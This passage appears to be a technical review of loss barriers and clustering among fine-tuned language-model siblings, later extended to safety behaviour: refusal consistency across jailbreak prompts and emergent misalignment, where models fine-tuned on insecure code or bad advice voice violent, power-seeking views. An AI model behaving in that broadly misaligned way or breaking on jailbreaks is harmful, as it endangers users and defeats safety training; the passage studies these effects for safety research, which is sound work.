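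| BERT, CoLA | Ordinary fine-tuning, different program | Small except for one run | One group and one outlier |
| BERT, MNLI | Classifier first, then the whole network | Much smaller | None clear, apart from a slight outlier |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | Ordinary fine-tuning | Similar to BERT's | None clear |

### RoBERTa on MNLI

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer, on about ten times as much text and with a slightly different objective. Its MNLI runs had gaps about as large as BERT's, but the grid of pairwise gaps showed no blocks of well-connected runs. The runs also did much better than BERT's on HANS-LO.

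High barriers therefore produce clusters only if they fall between particular groups of runs. Suppose six runs form two groups of three, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between groups. The eigenvalues used in spectral clustering are then 0, 0.6 and four 3.0s, and the large jump after the second suggests two clusters. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5 instead, the eigenvalues are 0 and five 3.0s, which suggests a single group. The algorithm still divided the RoBERTa runs in two, but only because it was set to produce two clusters.

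The RoBERTa runs may not share a basin either. With gaps as large as BERT's, many runs could lie somewhat apart from all the others. The sample could also have missed a very small heuristic cluster.

Juneja and colleagues suggest that clusters may be a sign that a model could still benefit from more pretraining. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa can't establish this, because the two models differ in several ways. Kwok and colleagues varied only the length of pretraining and found that more of it did not reliably lower the barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT. More pretraining might still remove the clusters without lowering the barriers, since RoBERTa's barriers weren't lower than BERT's either. One could test this by fine-tuning a hundred copies each of an early and a late checkpoint of the same BERT, then clustering each set.

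### Training the classifier first

In ordinary fine-tuning, the classifier on top of BERT starts with random weights, while the rest of the network is already trained. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studied a two-step alternative that first trains only the classifier, which is called linear probing, and then trains the whole network.

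They tested it on ten image benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing in-domain, but 7 points less accurate on the shifted data. The two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 point in-domain and 10 points on the shifted data.

Their explanation is easiest to see in a small linear model, where a matrix B turns an input x into features and a list of weights v turns the features into a prediction:

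```
prediction = v · (Bx)

change in B after one training example
    = step size × 2 × (y − prediction) × v xᵀ

y = the correct answer
```

If v is random, the error (y − prediction) is usually large, so the features of the training examples change a lot, in a direction that depends on v and therefore on the seed. Inputs orthogonal to all the training examples keep their old features. The classifier then adapts to the changed features and does badly on the unchanged ones. If v already fits the data well, the error is small and B hardly changes. In the image experiments, the two-step method changed the features 10 to 100 times less than ordinary fine-tuning.

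When Juneja and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI this way, the convexity gaps shrank dramatically and the strong clusters disappeared. They say this is to be expected because the first step is a convex problem. With the rest of the network fixed, each label's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and the loss is a convex function of the scores. Any two classifiers A and B therefore satisfy

```
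L(αA + (1 − α)B) ≤ αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)
```

for every α from 0 to 1, so there is no barrier between them. There are also no local minima in which a run could get stuck. Given enough training, all the classifiers approach the same lowest loss whatever their seeds, so the second step starts from nearly equivalent models.

But this explains only where the second step starts. Training the whole network is not a convex problem, and the runs still see the data in different orders. In Frankle's experiments, differences in data order and image alterations were enough to create barriers between image networks that started identical. The CoLA siblings apparently also started with the same classifier, and one still ended up apart from the rest.

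The important difference may be that the CoLA classifier was shared but untrained, whereas the two-step method provides one that already fits the data. Giving all the MNLI siblings the same random classifier could separate these effects. If the clusters remained, starting from a shared classifier would not be enough to remove them.

The two-step runs may also have smaller gaps simply because they end up closer together, so measuring the distances between them would help interpret the result.

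The method largely removed the clusters but changed HANS-LO accuracy only slightly, so it is not an obvious cure for the overlap heuristic. This fits the earlier estimate that cluster membership accounts for only about 29 percent of the variance in HANS-LO accuracy among ordinary runs. Juneja and colleagues also note that the resulting models are more alike, so combining their answers helps less.

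### Training program, optimizer and task

Hugging Face's CoLA training program produced higher barriers than Google's. Juneja and colleagues identify the main difference as Hugging Face's use of the same initial classifier for every run. This is unlikely to have caused the higher barriers, because removing a source of randomness should, if anything, make runs more alike.

The CoLA runs also trained for six epochs, compared with three for QQP. Unlike the QQP runs, they had no weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) and no warm-up (an initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero). Juneja and colleagues did not vary these settings one at a time, and they think chance probably determined whether a second cluster appeared in their CoLA runs.

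Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, did vary such settings separately, mostly in small image networks trained from random weights. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all weights, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. BERT's usual optimizer, AdamW, is a variant of Adam. The table shows how far test error rose along the line between two networks with one hidden layer, trained to recognize handwritten digits.

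| Optimizer and learning rate | Rise in test error (points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, high | 0.05 |
| Adam, medium | 0.06 |
| Adam, high | 2.86 |
| Adam, high, with warm-up | 0.23 |

Weight decay and batch size made little difference. The missing warm-up is therefore a plausible cause of the higher CoLA barriers, though the evidence is indirect. The digit networks had no pretraining, and Adam's high learning rate for them was 0.005, 250 times the rate used for BERT.

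#### Solutions that depend on the optimizer

Siblings all use the same optimizer, so it can't explain why some of them end up in one cluster and some in another. It could still determine which clusters exist and how many runs enter each. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the size of each update across the different directions of a weight matrix. With weight decay of strength λ, the two optimizers favor solutions that obey different limits:

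```
AdamW:  the largest single weight is at most 1/λ
Muon:   the largest singular value of each weight matrix is at most 1/λ
```

(The largest singular value is the most that a matrix can stretch any input.)

The researchers proved that in networks with one hidden layer, the perfect solutions within either limit form a connected set if the layer is wide enough. They also constructed a dataset for a network with two hidden neurons where the AdamW and Muon solutions are separate. Any path from one kind to the other, even a curved one, reaches a loss of at least ½.

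They found no such separation in small GPT-2 models. After aligning the models' symmetries, they joined an AdamW model to a Muon model by a path with one bend. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and it never exceeded 3.55 at the points they list in between. The singular values changed smoothly from one optimizer's typical pattern to the other's.

These models came from separate pretraining runs, and a bent path can go around a barrier that a straight line would cross. The results make it plausible that the optimizer affects which solutions fine-tuning reaches, but they don't show that it creates or removes clusters among siblings. Fine-tuning one set of BERT siblings with AdamW and another with Muon, with everything else fixed, would test whether it does.

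#### The choice of task

Altıntaş and colleagues found larger barriers on harder image datasets, after adjusting for accuracy. For the BERT clusters, the only clean comparison between tasks is MNLI against QQP, which used the same pretrained model and training recipe. Both sets of runs split into clusters, but both tasks involve comparing two sentences that may share words. The CoLA runs differed from these in both task and training program. Besides the task, the only factor varied more or less on its own in a search for clusters is whether the classifier was trained first.

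Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) also studied MNLI in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*. They used T5-base, which writes its answers as text. They fine-tuned pairs of models that differed in data order, or in random noise added to the initial weights, and tested 24 mixtures along the line between them. The pairs were generally well connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 training steps. Even two models trained on separate halves of MNLI connected well.

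This is evidence against large barriers between typical T5 runs, but not against a small second cluster. Each result is an average over three repetitions. If 12 percent of T5 runs fell into a second cluster, the chance that none of the three pairs spanned both clusters would be 49 percent. If one pair did cross a barrier, averaging would reduce the barrier's apparent height by two thirds.

### Averaging many text classifiers

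If clusters are common, averaging the weights of many fine-tuned models should sometimes give poor results. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested such averages, called soups, on images and text. A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup starts with the best model and adds the others in order of validation accuracy, keeping each one only if the average does not get worse.

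The experiments used 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs and 32 fine-tuned models for each combination of language model and text task. Some of the results are below, with CoLA correlations multiplied by 100. SST-2 is a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative.

| Model and test | Best single model | Uniform soup | Greedy soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 80.4 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
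| CLIP, shifted images | 47.8 | 51.5 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base, RTE | 61.0 | 52.7 | 61.7 |
| BERT-base, CoLA | 59.1 | 0.0 | 59.1 |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 92.5 | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| T5-base, CoLA | 58.8 | 12.3 | 60.2 |

Greedy soups beat the best single model in 10 of the 20 combinations of language model and text task, usually by less than a point. Uniform soups did not beat it in any of the 20, and some performed no better than guessing.

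Juneja and colleagues suggest that weight averages of fine-tuned text models ("soups") may fail because they fall on loss barriers. Nobody appears to have tested this. Wortsman and colleagues mapped the loss surface between image models but not between text models. Experiments on sibling models fine-tuned on MNLI support part of the idea, since mixtures on a barrier had lower in-domain accuracy.

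However, the models in the text soups were not siblings. Their learning rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.000001 to 0.001, so about a third were above 0.0001, at least five times the rate used for the MNLI siblings. Wortsman and colleagues saw barriers among image models mainly at high learning rates. They suggest that the wide range of settings may explain why uniform soups performed poorly on text.

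Heuristic clusters explain the CoLA result particularly poorly. The uniform BERT-base soup on CoLA had zero correlation with the correct labels, yet only one of the 48 CoLA siblings had substantial barriers with the others. A few runs with extreme learning rates are a more likely cause of the soup's failure. The models in the soups also had no new, randomly initialized classifier that could vary between runs, because BERT predicted the answer at a masked position.

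A direct test would average 20 MNLI siblings from the larger cluster, then replace half of them with siblings from the smaller cluster and average again. If barriers between clusters cause the problem, the first average should perform well and the second badly. Wortsman and colleagues did the first step with image models, improving accuracy by averaging 20 CLIP models that differed only in seed.

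### Low-rank adapters and larger models

Developers now often fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters (LoRA). For each chosen weight matrix W, training keeps W fixed and adjusts only two thin matrices, P and Q. The model then uses W + PQ in place of W.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* reported the LoRA barriers mentioned earlier, which grew with training but stayed below 0.35. It used Qwen 3.5 language models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights and trained one adapter for each of five areas: math, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. Each adapter's reference duration was the amount of training that gave the lowest validation loss.

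They credit the low-rank restriction with keeping the models in one basin, but the experiment can't confirm this because they did not fully fine-tune any models. Qin and colleagues found the opposite pattern with an older kind of adapter, which inserts small trainable modules into the network. Performance dropped significantly between adapters that started from different random weights, but not between fully fine-tuned models.

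Each Qwen model had only one adapter per area, so the study had no sibling runs that could form clusters. It also reports averages over pairs, which can hide a few high barriers. The value of 0.35 was not clearly harmless, since simple averages of the five adapters lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy when the adapters had trained for five times the reference duration.

Anyone measuring barriers between LoRA siblings should also average the products PQ rather than P and Q separately. Averaging the factors can create a barrier between adapters that make the same change, as in the earlier example of a network with two weights.

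#### Wide basins under random noise

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random noise to the weights of models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Scores on tests of knowledge, math, coding and safety hardly changed until the noise passed a certain level, then collapsed. These stable regions, called basins in the paper, were wider in larger models and widened during pretraining.

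This result with random noise is only weak evidence that all fine-tuned versions of a large model lie in one wide basin, because it reveals little about the line between two particular models. Among 7 billion weights, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any given line, with a typical cosine of about 0.00001. Chen and colleagues also looked for the most damaging direction and found that even a short move along it destroyed the model's abilities. Moves in the direction of actual fine-tuning were less damaging than that but more damaging than random ones, and performance deteriorated sooner when the new data differed from the original training data.

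They also prove a limit on how much fine-tuning can damage a model with a wide basin, but it applies only to tiny weight changes. For a basin of width 0.003 and an initial score of 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved a total distance of 0.004. A single Adam step that changes each of 7 billion weights by 0.00001 moves them a total distance of about 0.8, so the guarantee can't rule out barriers between ordinary fine-tuned models.

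These basins could also contain models with different heuristics. Chen and colleagues found basins when they scored each answer as right or wrong, but smooth changes when they used the probabilities that models assign to text. Convexity gaps use such probabilities, so a barrier could exist where the benchmark score is flat. Within a basin, the text a model wrote often changed while its final answers stayed correct. The MNLI clusters differ by only half a point on ordinary test data, and a flat benchmark score could easily hide a difference that small.

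Wide basins and small adapter barriers make it plausible that models fine-tuned from the same large model would connect more easily than those fine-tuned from BERT, but neither result shows that clusters are absent. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues that averaging fine-tuned versions of a large model is more likely to work than averaging independently trained models, because the fine-tuned versions share a long training history, but that this doesn't guarantee that any particular pair will combine well.

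As of December 2026, nobody appears to have directly replicated the BERT clusters on a newer language model. The nearest recent experiments lack an essential part of the original design. Tran and colleagues, for example, tested connectivity in small classifiers for news topics and film reviews, and found that models with linear connectivity generalized better. But their models were not siblings, because they re-initialized parts of each network and then aligned the results. They also did not look for clusters. A replication would need dozens of siblings of one newer model, the gap between every pair, and a diagnostic set on which the siblings differ.

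## Applying the test to larger generative models and safety behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model twice on the same data could produce one copy that reliably refuses dangerous requests and another that often complies, even if both fit the data equally well. If such copies fell into separate clusters, loss barriers might reveal the split before anyone knew which requests to test. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have measured both barriers and safety behavior across many generative models fine-tuned from the same base on the same data. Most relevant studies measured only behavior, and a few looked at the weights.

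### Refusals in 150 safety-trained models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from a public collection of language models with about a billion weights each. It covers 25 pretraining datasets, with three runs per dataset that differ only in seed. They gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, some of them refusals, and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely.

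Each of the 150 resulting models answered 3,212 prompts designed to get around safety training, 20 times per prompt. A classifier judged which answers were refusals, which gave every model a non-refusal rate for each prompt. The researchers then correlated these rates between models. With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for sampling noise:

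```
corrected correlation = r / √(ρ_A ρ_B)

r    = correlation between the rates of models A and B
ρ_A  = correlation between two halves of model A's own answers,
       adjusted to the full 20 answers (likewise ρ_B)
```

| What the two models have in common | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run (only the order of safety training differs) | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
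| Neither the pretraining run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

The three kinds of pair came in the same order on all 25 datasets. All the models had the same safety training, so most of the disagreement about which prompts to refuse must come from differences created in pretraining. Using different safety data in the supervised stage hardly changed the gap between the first two rows (0.178, against 0.175 for the same base models with the original data). The classifier missed many refusals, but the gap was similar when two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand.

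The seed number itself matters little. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, initial weights and data order. The safety-trained versions of these repeats correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with those of the original. Tiny differences in GPU arithmetic had made the weights diverge from the first step onward. By the end, the first repeat was 94 percent as far from the original as a run with a different seed. These weight distances are the study's geometric evidence, and its main experiments did not measure loss barriers.

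Post-training seeds seem to affect how often a model fails to refuse more than which prompts it refuses. They account for about 19 percent of the variance in the overall failure rate, compared with 32 percent for the pretraining run and 49 percent for the dataset. Siblings can differ in this rate and still have a correlation of 0.984, because correlation is unaffected by a uniform difference in level. If one sibling failed to refuse 5 percentage points more often on every prompt, the two would still correlate perfectly. The seed's effect on the rate is still modest, since the paper's figures imply a standard deviation of about 2 points between siblings, compared with 12 points on HANS-LO for the BERT siblings.

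Two siblings per pretraining run are too few to show clusters within any one run, but the 75 pairs together limit how large a split could be. Suppose 12 percent of siblings fell into a second cluster, as on MNLI, and the clusters differed as much as two pretraining runs do. About 21 percent of sibling pairs would then span both clusters, and the mean correlation could not exceed about 0.96 even if siblings within a cluster were identical. The measured 0.984 makes such a split unlikely. A narrower split is still possible, like the one among the BERT siblings, which agreed on most ordinary MNLI pairs. If it affected only a few dozen of the 3,212 prompts, it would barely lower the correlation.

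Pretraining does not always determine more of a model's behaviour than fine-tuning does. Chang and colleagues note that in suites of BERT models, a new fine-tuning seed changed task predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. One possible reason for the difference is that BERT receives a new classifier with random weights, whereas a generative model keeps its pretrained output layer. Another is that the safety training runs here differed only in the order of examples.

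Siblings can differ more when the fine-tuning data contain no safety examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the models with the harmfulness scores of 0.73 to 0.82 mentioned earlier were fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data. With 440 prompts and randomly sampled answers, five equally harmful models would typically differ by at most about 5 points by chance, so part of that 9-point range is probably real. However, this was the most extreme setting in the study, and the experiment did not measure loss barriers.

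### What pretraining carries into later training

Yang and Park found that pretraining had a similar influence on a reasoning task. They took ten public pretraining runs of Pythia at each of two sizes, differing only in seed, and fine-tuned them on facts about invented people, cities and countries. They then tested the models on "two-hop" questions, which require combining two facts, such as a person's city and that city's country. The models had seen both facts needed for each question but never the combination. After the same fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across the runs with 160 million weights and from 30 to 54 percent across those with 410 million.

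They then trained the weakest of the smaller models to imitate the internal features of a strong one. Imitating layer 10 of 12 raised its accuracy from 22 to 40 percent, while imitating layer 2 helped no more than a control that preserved the model's own features. So the useful difference between these runs lies in the later layers, as it seems to for the BERT siblings.

The Pythia experiments measured accuracy and features but not barriers, and ten runs are too few to reveal clusters. The results of the synthetic experiment, which had 278 runs, look more like a continuum with a long tail than a set of clusters. Yang and Park put 216 runs in their lowest tier, 47 in the next, 12 in the next and 3 in the highest, using cutoffs they chose themselves.

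Models that behave alike can also respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) split one partly pretrained model into six branches and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens of text. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. After subsequent DPO on ordinary preference data, refusal of harmful requests fell by 32 points in the branch that had finished on web text and by 24 points in the branch that had finished on safety-related text. With reinforcement learning on arithmetic, it fell by 17 and 6 points respectively.

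These branches would make a good test case. They are not siblings, because their pretraining data differ, but they share about 99 percent of their pretraining, so their weights should be more directly comparable than those of separate runs. The paper reports refusal rates rather than barriers. A barrier between the branches before DPO would suggest a difference that the behavioral tests at that stage had missed. The effect may be hard to find in models with long pretraining, since it shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the same amount of final text followed 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion.

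### Barriers and safety scores between generative models

Refusal patterns differ most between pretraining runs, where raw barriers are least informative. Li and Shen measured a barrier of 4.99 between two Pythia models with 410 million weights, one pretrained on the standard dataset and the other on a version without duplicates. The barrier fell to 0.37 after they aligned the models' symmetries, so symmetries accounted for most of it.

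A low barrier after alignment does not guarantee that a mixture of two models keeps their abilities. At a billion weights, the barrier on Wikipedia text was only 0.23, but the mixed model scored 64 percent on a set of science questions, compared with 84 percent for the original. The choice of text for measuring loss therefore matters a great deal.

Models that share a starting point avoid most of the problem of aligning their weights. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that models safety-tuned by different methods were linearly connected, and interprets this to mean that they share a single loss basin. This is evidence against a barrier between typical solutions. However, the study compared training methods rather than many seeds, so it could have missed a small cluster of unusual models.

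*Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) also interpolates between the weights of language models, but measures safety along the line instead of training loss. Its "safety basin" is therefore defined by model behavior. Safety and training loss can follow different patterns along the same line, as MNLI loss and HANS-LO loss did between the fine-tuned BERT models.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow task. In the original 2025 demonstration, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then expressed violent and power-seeking views when asked unrelated questions.

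Emergent misalignment resembles the BERT case in that training examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (behave badly), so sibling models could in principle split between the two. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the broad solution more stable and easier to reach in training.

#### Searching for better-aligned solutions

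Zhang and colleagues tried to reach other solutions by changing the learning rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, using low-rank adapters. Some schedules repeatedly raised the learning rate, which might push a run out of one low-loss region into another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score, and recorded the largest difference on the 0-to-100 alignment scale.

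| Questions in the test | Largest advantage at lower loss (points) |
|---|---|
| 24 from the original misalignment study | 16–17 |
| 200 general user questions | about 4 |
| 320 questions about harmful topics | 1.5–2.1 |

The large gap on 24 questions was therefore probably mostly noise. Training loss still predicted misalignment well. Its correlation with the alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 questions, so runs that fitted the bad advice more closely tended to be less aligned.

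Zhang and colleagues conclude that their runs may share one minimum, or may sit in different minima that all produce misalignment. Without barrier measurements, their data cannot distinguish these possibilities. The result is evidence against a better-aligned solution that an ordinary schedule change would easily reach. It is only weak evidence against a rare one, because the search covered one model and one dataset and did not use dozens of seeds.

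#### Stopping before the behavior spreads

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. The models completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the insecure version scored for the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed. Training ran for 40 steps, and a "safe" step is the last checkpoint before a significant effect appeared.

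| Model | Drop in score, seed 100 | Drop in score, seed 200 | Last safe step, seed 100 | Last safe step, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 24 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | – | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | – | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | – | 32 |

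Three models passed the significance test on only one of their two seeds. In each case, both seeds moved in the same direction, so the runs may differ only in degree.

In five of the seven significant cases, the last safe checkpoint had learned at least 90 percent of the coding task. The other two had learned 75 and 87 percent. Early stopping worked less well when models were fine-tuned on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the same test, and none could avoid this while still learning 90 percent of the task. The medical training content overlaps with questions about harm, so learning the task partly meant failing the test.

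These figures probably overstate the benefit of early stopping somewhat. Schreiber and Goldstein used the same test to choose the stopping points and to measure misalignment, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

A single run can be aligned at one stage and misaligned later, so learning the task does not by itself commit the model to the broad solution. If solutions lie in discrete basins, the weights might cross from one basin into another during training, or behavior might change gradually within one basin. Schreiber and Goldstein did not measure barriers, but anyone with the checkpoints could interpolate between the last safe one and the final one and record the loss on insecure code.

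Differences in timing between runs could also be mistaken for clusters. The two Qwen3-235B runs had last safe steps of 24 and 12, so a comparison at step 20 would show one aligned and one misaligned run, although both ended up misaligned. A study of clusters should therefore compare runs at several points in training, not just at one fixed step.

### Designing a full test

A useful test starts with a small pilot to find a behavior that varies between siblings. Refusal patterns after standard safety training look like a poor choice because siblings agree on them so closely. Emergent misalignment may be better, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In those experiments, similarities between adapter weights sometimes changed, but not reliably when behavior changed. The pilot should also include several pretraining runs, because Yang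 and Park found that the fine-tuning seed had large effects only in borderline networks.

The main experiment then needs dozens of models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. About 40 would usually include at least two members of a cluster that contains 12 percent of such models. For a model with a billion weights, safety training like that of Chang and colleagues takes about 30 GPU-hours, so 40 runs would take about 1,200. Fine-tuning adapters on a few thousand examples would take much less compute. Repeating the experiment with a checkpoint from a second pretraining run would show whether the clusters come from the task or from one particular checkpoint.

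#### The diagnostic set

One overall safety score is not enough to compare models' safety behavior. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misaligned behavior in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different profiles. For example, sibling models might differ in deception but not in violence, and an average would hide that difference.

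The set also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts alone. The branch that Lu and colleagues trained on safety text also refused harmless requests more often. Several hundred questions per behavior would help avoid the false gaps that appeared with 24.

#### The loss

For supervised fine-tuning, the natural loss to use is the average per-token loss on held-out answers from the fine-tuning dataset, excluding prompt tokens. Barrier heights on this scale are not comparable with BERT's. Even a rise of 0.1 per token lowers the probability of a whole 200-token answer by a factor of e²⁰, or almost 500 million.

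DPO creates a further problem because its loss depends on a second model:

```
DPO loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(p(good) / p_ref(good))
                    − ln(p(bad) / p_ref(bad)) ] )

p      = probability that the trained model gives an answer
p_ref  = probability that the reference model gives it
σ(z)   = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
β      = a constant that controls how far the model can move
```

The DPO loss is computed relative to a reference model, normally the run's own checkpoint from before DPO. If two siblings have different reference checkpoints, their losses are on different scales, and a mixture of their weights has no reference of its own. Starting all the DPO runs from the same checkpoint avoids both problems. If the siblings already differ before DPO, one can use a single fixed reference for every model or measure the supervised loss.

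#### Alignment and controls

The test should include learned matching on a sample of high-barrier pairs, to rule out symmetries as the cause of the barriers. With low-rank adapters, the averages should again use the complete weight changes.

A positive control would help researchers interpret a failure to find barriers. They could deliberately train two models from the same checkpoint, one that gives bad advice only in its training domain and one that gives it in other domains too. If even these two showed no barrier, the absence of barriers among ordinary siblings would be little evidence that they had learned the same rule.

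#### Comparison with direct testing

Finally, barriers have to predict something that a behavioral test needing little compute does not. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a random set of 50 prompts was enough to match a model to its pretraining run 98 percent of the time. Generating and judging 20 answers to each of about 6,200 prompts took less than two GPU-hours per model, or about 75 GPU-hours for 40 siblings.

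Measuring barriers may take less compute than it seems, because a model can score an existing answer in one pass but has to generate a new one token by token. For 40 siblings, an eleven-point grid requires evaluating 7,060 models, including the siblings. With 512 examples each, that is about 3.6 million scored answers, compared with about 5 million generated ones for the behavioral test. A fair comparison would give both methods the same computing budget and test how well each predicts failures on new prompts, with rules fixed in advance as in the early-diagnosis protocol.

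Building on the experiment by Lu and colleagues, researchers could also measure the barriers, test behavior, then give every sibling the same further training and record how much less each one refuses. If the clusters predicted these drops among siblings that had scored alike before this training, the barriers would provide information that direct testing at that point could not.
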